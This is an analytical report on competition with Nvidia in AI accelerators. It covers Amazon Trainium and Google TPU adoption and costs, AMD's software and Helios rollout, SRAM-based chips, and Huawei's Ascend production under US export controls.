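In December 2024, SemiAnalysis wrote that Trainium2 was "not a proven 'training' chip" and expected most of the chips to be used for inference. Amazon was then planning Project Rainier, a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, and had no other major customer for the chips. Amazon opened the cluster in October 2025 with nearly 500,000 chips.

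Amazon has deployed 1.4 million Trainium chips of all generations, and Claude now runs on more than a million Trainium2 chips, according to daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. A million Trainium2 chips equal about 660,000 H100e, or almost 40% of OpenAI's estimated total at the end of 2025. Use at that scale shows that Trainium works for at least some frontier workloads.

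It is less clear how much frontier training Trainium does. In April 2026, Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", but Amazon also rents out Nvidia GPUs. Training, research and internal use made up at least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, but Anthropic didn't publish the split by chip. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes spare links between chips and switches that technicians can replace while the servers keep running. But it has published nothing as detailed as Google's account of the time lost in training Gemini 2.5. So there is no public proof that Trainium meets the reliability condition, though Anthropic presumably has the data.

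In April 2026, Anthropic committed to buy Trainium2 through Trainium4 and expected large amounts of Trainium3 capacity later that year. OpenAI has agreed to take 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to daily.dev. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target* reported in December 2026 that Odyssey, a much smaller company, had used Trainium3 to train a model that simulates physical environments and had licensed the model to more than ten companies.

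The table separates chips in use from orders and plans.

| Customer | Chip | In use by late 2026 | Ordered, planned or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | TPU | Rented chips and the first leased systems | About 3.5 GW from 2027, more from 2028 |
| Meta | TPU | Chips serving models, number undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Oracle | TPU | None | First chips in 2027 |
| OpenAI | TPU | Began renting in 2025, current use undisclosed | Purchase reported, no terms |
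| Anthropic | Trainium | Over 1 million Trainium2 | Trainium3 and Trainium4, part of at least $110 billion to Amazon |
| OpenAI | Trainium | Undisclosed | 2 GW |
| Odyssey | Trainium | One model trained on Trainium3 | Undisclosed |

### Are they cheaper?

Most claims that these chips save money come from the companies that sell them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says Trainium offers "high performance at significantly lower cost". The chief executive of Odyssey, an Amazon customer, said at Amazon's conference that Trainium3 gave his company 3.5 times the performance per dollar. That figure means little without knowing which chips, software and rental prices Odyssey compared.

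Anthropic's contracts allow a rough independent check for TPUs. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* describes a five-year TPU lease worth $125.2 billion, which is probably part of the $161.2 billion total. If the lease covers the 3.5 gigawatts ordered in April, the price is about $36 billion per gigawatt, before interest. Converge Digest reports a similar price for another part of Anthropic's expansion, with $35 billion of financing for slightly more than a gigawatt.

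Huang has put Nvidia's revenue from a gigawatt of Rubin systems at up to $40 billion. Patel estimates that the whole gigawatt costs about $50 billion, which leaves $10 billion for everything else. If everything else costs the same with TPUs, a gigawatt of TPUs costs $46 billion, or 8% less. TPUs would then be cheaper for the work done only if each gigawatt did more than 92% as much useful work as a gigawatt of Rubin. The estimate could easily be off by more than 8%, so it doesn't prove that either chip is cheaper, but it suggests that an outside customer's savings are modest unless TPUs also do more work per watt. Google's own savings are probably larger, because it doesn't pay itself a profit margin.

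There is little public evidence on how much work these chips do per watt. Anthropic's first order of a million TPU v7 chips provides 2.3 million H100e. If it draws between one and two gigawatts, that is 1.2 million to 2.3 million H100e per gigawatt. GB300s provide about 1.3 million H100e per gigawatt, at half a million chips per gigawatt. TPU v7 therefore looks at least roughly equal to the GB300 on power efficiency, but Rubin is much faster and is more fairly compared with TPU 8t.

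To break even with a GB300 at 8 bits and equal utilisation, Trainium3 would have to cost half as much, including its share of the building and electricity. A buyer who can use 4-bit arithmetic would need a discount of more than 80%. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* reports that Amazon presented results from InferenceX in December. If SemiAnalysis adds Trainium to its regular tests, buyers will be able to check Amazon's claims about inference.

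### Do they work only for companies with large engineering teams?

The record so far mostly supports this objection. Anthropic told investors that the software it uses to assign work to Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs took "years of significant investment" to build. The other large customers, Meta and OpenAI, also have many kernel engineers.

But these few companies buy most of the world's frontier compute, and the engineers cost little by comparison. The $50 million a year assumed earlier for 100 engineers is 0.16% of the average annual rent on Anthropic's Broadcom leases. Even a team ten times as large would cost less than 2% of that rent. Finding enough engineers with the right skills is probably harder than paying them.

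Google and Amazon are also trying to make their chips easier to use. Developers used to need Google's own framework, JAX, to run the most popular serving programs on TPUs. In October 2026, Google released TorchTPU, open-source software that lets PyTorch models train and run on TPUs without a rewrite, according to ServerNews' *Oracle станет первым гиперскейлером, предлагающим Google TPU*. Amazon says that moving a PyTorch model to Trainium3 requires changing one line of code. These are the chipmakers' own claims, and a model that runs unchanged may still run too slowly to save money. Odyssey's model is promising for smaller customers, but it is a single case.

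Amazon's purchases suggest that many customers still want Nvidia GPUs. Amazon plans to install another 2 million of them over two years, according to Goldstuck. Its stated rate of one AI chip every 14 seconds comes to about 2.25 million a year. If a million of those are Nvidia's and the rest are Trainium3, Nvidia supplies about 60% of the added 8-bit compute, even if the Nvidia GPUs are no faster than the GB300.

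Anthropic also had financial reasons to choose Google's and Amazon's chips. Both companies have invested heavily in it, and Broadcom has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion, about a third of the cost of the $125.2 billion lease. Anthropic might have bought fewer of their chips without that money. Nvidia also finances its customers, and has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, according to Parekh. If Meta trained a frontier model on TPUs, that would be better evidence of their technical merit, because Meta can pay for its own chips and already has large numbers of Nvidia's.

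## Have AMD and the newer chip designers met them?

AMD comes closest. Its newest accelerator beats Nvidia's current one on several specifications, but its first rack-scale system began reaching customers only in late 2026. No developer appears to have announced a frontier model trained on AMD chips. Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Cerebras and Groq have mostly aimed their chips at inference or at recommending content, so they compete with Nvidia for only part of the work.

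### The MI300X on paper and in use

AMD launched the MI300X in late 2023 with 2.4 times the memory of Nvidia's H100 and a peak speed one-third higher in 16-bit arithmetic. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) spent five months testing whether buyers could get that performance, and reported the results in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*. They multiplied matrices of the sizes Meta used to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At 16 bits, the H100 reached about 720 trillion operations a second, or 73% of its peak, and the MI300X about 620 trillion, or 47%. At 8 bits, the H100 was 29% faster than the MI300X.

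The MI300X got that far only with a custom version of the software, which AMD's engineers supplied and which took around five hours to build. Nvidia's standard release worked immediately. One bug made two PyTorch commands for the same multiplication run at different speeds because one still called a slower library.

On publicly available software, Nvidia's H100 and H200 trained all four test models faster than AMD's MI300X, in some cases by more than 2.5 times. With an experimental version of AMD's software, the MI300X beat both Nvidia chips on two Llama models at 16 bits, so the hardware could do more than most customers could get from it. An MI300X cluster was cheaper to own than an Nvidia one, but it did less training per dollar on the public software and more on some of AMD's custom builds.

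The links between chips were also weak. Each of the eight GPUs in a server had a separate connection of 64 gigabytes per second to each of the others, so when *n* GPUs worked together, each could send

(*n* − 1) × 64 gigabytes per second.

An MI300X can send data to the other seven GPUs in its server at a combined 448 GB/s, almost the same as the H100's 450 GB/s. But it can send only 64 GB/s to any one of them, whereas Nvidia's switches let any two H100s in a server communicate at the full 450 GB/s. When 32 GPUs in several servers combined their results, the MI300X ran at half the speed of the H100.

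### A model trained entirely on AMD hardware

The American company Zyphra showed a year later that a skilled team could work around these problems. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Zyphra trained ZAYA1-base with help from IBM and AMD. The model has 8.3 billion parameters and uses 760 million of them for each token. Each MI300X had its own 400-gigabit Pollara network card, which AMD developed to improve communication between servers.

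The team fitted the model to the chip. Each MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole model and work on its own share of the text, so there was little need to split calculations between chips. The team also chose matrix sizes that ran fast on the MI300X and wrote their own kernels for the step that updates the parameters. They report that the model performs about as well as the open models Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B.

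Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. ZAYA1-base processed roughly 14.2 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × 0.76 billion × 14.2 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The same formula gives about fifty times as much for DeepSeek-V3. A model that size doesn't fit on one chip, so training it would need much of the communication that Zyphra avoided. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) covers a later model that Zyphra trained and fine-tuned on the same kind of equipment and leaves much larger models to future work. Zyphra's results are good evidence that AMD's chips train models correctly, but they don't settle whether a frontier-sized cluster of them would be efficient or reliable.

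### The generations since

AMD's MI355X, from 2025, roughly matches Nvidia's Blackwell generation in published specifications. The MI455X, the main chip in the MI400 generation, competes with Nvidia's Rubin. AMD sells it in a rack called Helios, which links 72 GPUs, as Nvidia's NVL72 does. The Rubin bandwidth in the table is Nvidia's marketed figure.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit rate (petaFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | GPUs in a tightly linked group |
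|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 2.6 | 192 | 5.3 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 5 | 288 | 8 | 8 |
| AMD MI455X | 20 | 432 | 23.3 | 72 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 | 288 | 22 | 72 |

AMD gets this lead by using more silicon and memory. The MI455X contains more logic silicon than any other accelerator package on sale, according to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026). It has twelve HBM stacks to Rubin's eight, or 31% more per unit of peak 8-bit speed, which is a disadvantage while memory is scarce. But its compute dies use TSMC's N2 process, so AMD depends less on the crowded N3 lines.

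In November 2026, AMD announced the MI450X, a version of the MI455X with only 288 gigabytes of memory. ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* reports that the two chips have the same speed and memory bandwidth. AMD has therefore probably kept all twelve memory stacks and made each one shorter, as SK Hynix's customers were planning to do.

AMD also published an inference result for the MI455X of 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1, 30% more than Nvidia's latest published result for Rubin. AMD ran the test itself, following MLPerf's method, and chose the "offline" version, which has no limit on response time. That favours a chip with a lot of memory, because it can handle more requests at once. Per gigabyte of HBM, the MI455X's throughput was about 13% lower than Rubin's.

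### Does the software keep up?

Independent inference results for AMD have been mixed but are improving. *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found after six months of tests that the better chip depended on the task. AMD's MI355X trailed Nvidia's chips by many months on DeepSeek-R1 when several servers shared the work, but it has caught up with Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, on MiniMax M3, a newer model.

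The remaining problems come mostly from combining techniques. Large inference services use some servers to process the user's input and others to generate the answer, and they spread a model's experts over many GPUs. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's software supported each of these techniques but often failed when they were combined. In one case, a kernel read uninitialised memory, and DeepSeek-R1 produced fluent answers that scored zero on a test of school mathematics. AMD fixed that bug in June 2026, but with 64 simultaneous requests the score was still about 80% instead of 94%.

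Some of this work must be redone for Helios because the MI455X uses a different instruction set from the MI355X. In July 2026, none of the main software could spread a model's experts across a Helios rack, although that is one of the best reasons to link 72 GPUs. AMD's engineers also complained that they had too few GPUs for testing. The company had less than a tenth of the stable development capacity that Nvidia gives its own teams.

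Coding agents may help AMD more than Nvidia because AMD has more software to write. Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD hardware. Shan and colleagues once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia. They now rate its chances highly if it gets its engineers more GPUs and can build Helios reliably. AMD has less of a track record in training. It had no MLPerf Training results in December 2024, and two years later it still skipped the two largest models.

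### How much of the promised capacity has arrived?

OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators, and Meta agreed to the same amount in February 2026. Anthropic followed in July with up to 2 gigawatts. Very little of this was running by November 2026.

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had planned to start deploying OpenAI's first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*. In July, The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported that Helios would begin shipping by the end of September. OpenAI expected to bring its first racks online in the fourth quarter, with faster growth through 2027, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026).

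Shan and colleagues were already describing a slow start to production. A Helios rack has 1,728 cables on the switch side alone, any of which can fail during assembly. Nvidia had similar trouble with cables in its GB200 racks and removed them from the Rubin compute trays, but AMD had settled its design by then. AMD's signals also weaken so much on the way to the switches that each rack needs more than 550 extra chips to restore them.

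In November, *AMD установила первые системы Helios в дата-центрах крупнейшего партнёра по ИИ* (2026) reported that Meta had AMD's first Helios racks and was testing them. Neither company disclosed how many. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, puts AMD's third-quarter data-centre revenue at $8.5 billion, but that includes sales of ordinary server processors.

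AMD's revenue forecast gives a rough idea of the volume. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026) reports that AMD expects total revenue to rise from $13.4 billion in the third quarter to about $17 billion in the fourth, as Helios production grows. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the price of a rack at $5 million to $5.5 million. If Helios accounted for the whole increase at that price, AMD would sell about 690 racks, or 50,000 GPUs. The first gigawatt requires several times as many. The number could be lower if server processors account for part of the increase, or higher if sales of older chips fall.

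The size of these orders is also poor evidence that the buyers think AMD's chips are as good as Nvidia's. OpenAI and Meta can each acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing as they deploy the chips and AMD's share price rises. The last shares become available only if the price reaches $600. At that price, 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt of chips. Shan and colleagues put the full rebate at close to 105% of the purchase price. With a rebate that large, AMD's chips can be worth buying even if they do much less work than Nvidia's.

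Meta's order may add little to frontier training. Most of it is for a half-size MI455X with four compute dies instead of eight and six shorter memory stacks instead of twelve. Meta's recommendation teams chose this design, while the group that builds its frontier models preferred Rubin. Meta already uses AMD chips for some training, as well as for ranking and recommendation. But by July Meta was reviewing its infrastructure strategy, so the mix could change.

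Microsoft's history with AMD shows how long a supplier can lose a customer after a bad chip generation. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) lists Microsoft's Azure cloud among the early users of the MI300X. Microsoft then skipped the next two AMD chips because of unreliable memory and poor software, and is returning only with Helios.

### In-house chips at Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

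These three companies are also designing accelerators for their own use, so they can choose the work that suits each chip. The table lists their public statements and Broadcom's deliveries to OpenAI.

| Chip | Main purpose | Stage | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Inference, including OpenAI's models | In Microsoft's data centres since January 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Meta MTIA | Ranking and recommendation, with later versions for generative AI | In production | Hundreds of thousands by March 2026 |
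| OpenAI's first chip | Mainly inference | First deliveries in 2026 | 10 GW planned by the end of 2029 |

Maia 200 has 216 gigabytes of HBM and uses TSMC's N3 process, so it competes with Nvidia's chips for the same scarce memory and manufacturing capacity. Microsoft also planned to use it to generate training data. Meta's chips have reached a larger known volume than Microsoft's or OpenAI's. This is weak evidence that they could train a large language model, because their work of choosing which posts and advertisements to show takes far less arithmetic per request than running such a model. Air Street Press noted in July that OpenAI's chip had not yet shipped at volume.

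### Chips that keep the model in SRAM

Cerebras's and Groq's chips, like Amazon's Trainium3SR, keep a model's parameters in SRAM instead of HBM, so data travels a very short distance over a huge number of wires. Cerebras leaves almost the whole wafer as one chip instead of cutting it into dies. Its third-generation chip, the WSE-3, covers 46,225 square millimetres and has about 900,000 small cores, each with its own memory. Some cores on every wafer are faulty, so the design includes spares and routes data around the bad ones.

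Groq connects hundreds of ordinary-sized chips. Its compiler schedules in advance when each chip will calculate and send data, so the chips don't lose time coordinating during the run.

The gain is faster output for each user. Reading DeepSeek-V3's parameters from HBM at 8 terabytes per second limits one user to about 220 tokens a second. Cerebras says its wafer's memory bandwidth is 21,000 terabytes per second. At that rate, reading the parameters would take less than 0.002 milliseconds per token, and other delays would limit the speed. In February 2026, OpenAI began offering a small coding model on Cerebras systems at more than 1,000 tokens a second.

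SRAM's drawback is its low capacity. It usually needs six transistors per bit, while the DRAM in HBM needs one transistor and one capacitor, and memory makers can stack DRAM dies. A whole Cerebras wafer holds 44 gigabytes, slightly more than one of the MI455X's twelve HBM stacks.

Training needs even more memory because, besides the parameters, the system has to store the adjustment it calculates for each one and extra, more precise copies. Together these commonly take 16 bytes per parameter, or 10.7 terabytes for DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. The table shows how many chips that would fill, excluding the memory needed for intermediate results. "Groq 3" is the version that Nvidia announced in 2026.

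| Chip | Memory (GB) | Chips to store the model for inference at 8 bits | Chips to store its training data structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI455X | 432 | 2 | 25 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 | 3 | 38 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 | 16 | 244 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 | 1,342 | about 21,500 |

Cerebras avoids this problem in training by keeping the parameters in separate memory units and sending them to the wafer one layer at a time. Training processes many tokens with each layer before it needs the next, so the slower external memory delays training less than it would delay inference. The Emirati company G42 and its partners trained a language model with 30 billion parameters on Cerebras machines, but no developer has reported a frontier-scale run on them.

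Long conversations are a problem in inference too. Shan and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 needs about 290 megabytes to store a conversation of 8,192 tokens. In their recordings of coding agents, the median input was 140,000 tokens, which would take about 5 gigabytes. A Cerebras wafer could hold only eight such conversations, even if it stored none of the model.

Chip companies are therefore pairing SRAM chips with GPUs. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and hired its founder. Groq continued as a separate company, although Air Street Press calls the deal an acquisition. Nvidia's GPUs store the conversation and handle attention, while the Groq chips do much of the remaining computation for each new token. AMD has a similar agreement with Cerebras, under which AMD's GPUs process the input and Cerebras's wafers generate the answer.

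### Which condition fails most often?

These companies most often fall short on supply. Google keeps most of its TPUs for itself, AMD is only starting to deliver its gigawatts of chips, and OpenAI's chip has just begun to ship. Software has held AMD back more visibly than the others, partly because AMD sells to customers who bring their own code. When a model is difficult to run on their own chips, Microsoft and Meta can keep it on Nvidia's, and outsiders never see the problem. Groq's chips have too little memory to train large models on their own, however many Nvidia can make.

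"Large-scale use" has no standard definition, so the table states the milestone for each supplier.

| Supplier | First relevant chip | First large-scale use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU, 2015 | Training the PaLM language model, 2022 | 7 years |
| Amazon | Trainium, 2022 | Project Rainier, 2025 | 3 years |
| AMD | MI300X, 2023 | Helios, starting in late 2026 | At least 3 years |
| Meta | MTIA, 2023 | Hundreds of thousands of chips for recommendation by 2026 | About 3 years |
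| Microsoft | Maia 100, 2023 | Not disclosed | – |
| Cerebras | First wafer-sized chip, 2019 | Serving an OpenAI model, 2026 | 7 years |

Google, Amazon, AMD and Cerebras all needed at least two generations of chips to meet these requirements. OpenAI wants to go from its first chip to 10 gigawatts of chips in little more than three years. At half a million chips per gigawatt, that is about 5 million chips, ten times as many as Amazon had in Project Rainier when it opened.

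## How far can Huawei and other Chinese makers go without foreign suppliers?

Huawei already makes accelerators in large numbers, but most of its 2026 output relies on foreign parts or on slow substitutes for HBM. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese designers need a domestic replacement for each input because export controls cut them off from TSMC and the Korean memory makers.

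### What the rules allow in late 2026

Nvidia can't sell its Blackwell or Rubin chips to China, but it may be allowed to sell the older H200. In January 2026, the United States replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Shipments to China may not exceed half the number that US customers buy for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, which face a 25% tariff as they pass through the country. Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

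Few of these chips have arrived, because Beijing has restricted imports to push companies towards domestic chips. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each (Reuters, via Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason.

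An H200 has the same peak 8-bit rate as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to 600,000 H100e, more than Huawei's entire output in 2025. For now, Beijing's policy is therefore also keeping a lot of computing power from Chinese developers.

The controls also cover the inputs. A December 2024 rule added HBM, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out the checks that foundries and packaging companies must make on their customers.

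Until recently, Chinese companies could rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy, from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). A chip's total processing performance is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

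### Logic dies from SMIC

China's leading foundry, SMIC, can't buy EUV machines, so it uses older lithography machines that need several exposures to print the finest patterns. Each extra exposure takes machine time and must line up with the earlier ones. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the version of TSMC's N3 that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

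SMIC also loses more dies to defects. In a simple model with randomly scattered defects,

share of working dies = e^(−die area × defects per unit area).

Large dies therefore have the lowest yields. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Patel uses a yield of 20% as an example of a poor result. If 20% of the larger dies work, the formula gives 38% for the smaller ones. A wafer fits about 80 of the larger dies or about 140 of the smaller, so working dies per wafer rise from 16 to 53.

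Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by a factor of two or more. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre output five-fold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies current output of about 20,000.

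SMIC's capacity looks sufficient for Huawei's current plans under either estimate. Epoch AI expects about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which need 2.14 million dies. At 53 working dies per wafer, that takes about 3,400 wafers a month. If only 10% of the dies worked, it would take about 13,000 wafers a month. That is still within the lower estimate, but it would leave SMIC little capacity for Huawei's phones or for other Chinese chip designers. Tom's Hardware emphasizes SMIC's weak yields more and expects 950 production to fall short of demand, but such a shortfall wouldn't show that logic dies are the scarce part.

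Huawei has also drawn on a stockpile of Ascend dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. More than 2.9 million of them reached Huawei in violation of the export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. That was enough for 800,000 single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out by mid-2026, and Epoch AI assumes Huawei will have used them all by the end of the year.

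### Memory is the tighter limit

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both identify HBM as the binding constraint. Patel and colleagues point out that in trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax controls on HBM, not on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

China had acquired about 13 million foreign HBM stacks by September 2025, most from Samsung before the controls took effect. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Some HBM kept arriving afterwards. The Russian outlet CNews reported in September 2026 that two Asian suppliers had sold China non-functional chips with HBM attached, and that, according to Reuters' sources, Chinese companies still buy HBM on the grey market at higher prices.

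Huawei's product range now depends on the kinds of memory it can get. The 950PR uses a slower memory, probably similar to the low-power DRAM in phones, which China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, can produce in volume. The chip reads only 1.6 terabytes per second from memory, half as much as the 910C, so Huawei sells it for processing a user's input, where arithmetic matters more than bandwidth. The 950DT has the same logic dies but reads 4 terabytes per second, and Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for that chip.

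The unit counts below are Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026. The H100e figures are based on each chip's peak rate, and their sum is within 1% of Epoch AI's total of 880,000.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 | 43% |
| 910C | Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 335,000 | 38% |
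| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 | 14% |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% |

Only the third row shows what China can produce with its own HBM, and its figure may be too high. In April 2026, CXMT was still making its HBM3 only in trial runs, according to *Chiny bawią się w obiecanki cacanki. Realnego postępu brak* (Telepolis, 2026). *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that by late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer. Without the 240,000 chips in that row, Huawei's output would be about 14% lower.

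SemiAnalysis was much more pessimistic than Epoch AI about 2026. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that Huawei would make fewer chips than in 2025 unless smuggling continued. Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM is similar, but it reaches 1.5 million chips by including the 950PR and assuming that more foreign memory is left. Patel and colleagues had dismissed low-power memory as unsuitable for large-scale inference. Tom's Hardware reports strong orders for the 950PR from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which suggests that Patel and colleagues underestimated demand for it, though these buyers have few alternatives.

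The shortage is also raising prices. CNews reports that the price of the 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000, and that Huawei now asks over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card. Epoch AI had assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which made the two equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. At the new price, the 950DT offers about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

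### Packaging, and what changes by 2028

Huawei needs domestic packaging both to make HBM stacks and to put them in a package with the logic. SK Hynix and Samsung stack their own HBM, whereas CXMT depends partly on outside packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu to drill the vertical connections and stack the dies. JCET showed an HBM3E design in 2026 that moves 960 gigabytes per second per stack, but Telepolis reports that Chinese companies lack the capacity to make it in volume.

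Packaging will matter more for Huawei's next chips. The company plans to quadruple performance from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's next process increases transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the gain will have to come from making dies larger or putting more of them in each package, both of which reduce yields.

Epoch AI expects weak chips to replace scarce memory as the main problem by 2028. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, the gap in output would be

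Nvidia's lead in total computing power = its lead in HBM supply × its lead in computing power per gigabyte.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will have 73 times as much HBM as Huawei and get nearly 3 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it would produce about 200 times as much computing power overall. For 2028, it expects those leads to be 11 times and 9 times, or about 100 times combined. Chinese memory makers would close most of the HBM gap, but Huawei's output would rise only from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to 1%, because Nvidia's lead per gigabyte would roughly triple. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made in 2028, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

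The forecast depends on how quickly CXMT can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that, once it has the equipment, CXMT could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half its wafers. That would raise chip output well above their near-term forecast, but wouldn't make each chip faster.

### Offsetting weaker chips with more of them

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks into one tightly connected group. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, from the same period, occupies a single rack. Copper cables can connect chips within one rack but can't reach across 16, so Huawei uses thousands of optical links, which carry data as light.

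In the table, the arithmetic is the dense 16-bit peak, and the power figures are SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimates for the complete systems.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Total arithmetic (petaFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Arithmetic per chip (petaFLOP/s) | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 560 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Arithmetic per watt (teraFLOP/s) | 0.54 | 1.24 | 0.43 |

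Huawei's system is faster in total than Nvidia's but needs 2.3 times as much electricity for the same arithmetic. At 300 petaFLOP/s, Huawei's system draws about 560 kilowatts, while Nvidia's hardware would draw about 240. This is less of a handicap than the ratio suggests, because the extra electricity costs much less than the chips. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, it costs about $200,000 a year, while 384 chips at 110,000 yuan each cost over $6 million.

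The greater drawback is memory use. Both systems have eight HBM stacks on every chip, so a CloudMatrix uses 3,072 stacks and an NVL72 uses 576. Huawei needs 3.2 times as many stacks per unit of arithmetic, so making up for weak chips by using more of them increases its need for HBM, the part it finds hardest to get.

Huawei plans to build much larger systems. In September 2025, it announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the end of 2026, with 8,192 Ascend 950DTs and 8 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits. The Atlas 960, planned for a year later, is due to have 15,488 chips and 30 exaFLOP/s. A Rubin NVL72 reaches about 1.3 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits, so the Atlas 950 would have more than six times the computing power with 114 times as many chips. Google's largest TPU v7 pod has about five times the computing power of the Atlas 950 with only slightly more chips. If Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 950DTs is right,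 a year's production would fill at most 39 Atlas 950s.

### Have Ascend chips trained frontier models?

The best evidence on training is Huawei's own report, from May 2025, that it trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 Ascend chips with a model FLOP utilisation of 30%. If these were 910Bs, the cluster had about 2,100 H100e, roughly the same as the 2,048 Nvidia GPUs that DeepSeek used for V3. The run shows that Ascend chips can train a large model when Huawei's own engineers run them, but not that Ascend clusters work at the size of the largest American runs. Meta had used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3 a year earlier.

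Other developers have trained smaller or more specialised models on Ascend. Zhipu, a Beijing company, said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Huawei hardware.

DeepSeek had more trouble. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia for training. Patel and colleagues also say that Huawei's chips delayed the model. One failed attempt doesn't prove that the chips can't train such a model, but DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at low-level programming, so most other Chinese developers would probably have found it at least as hard.

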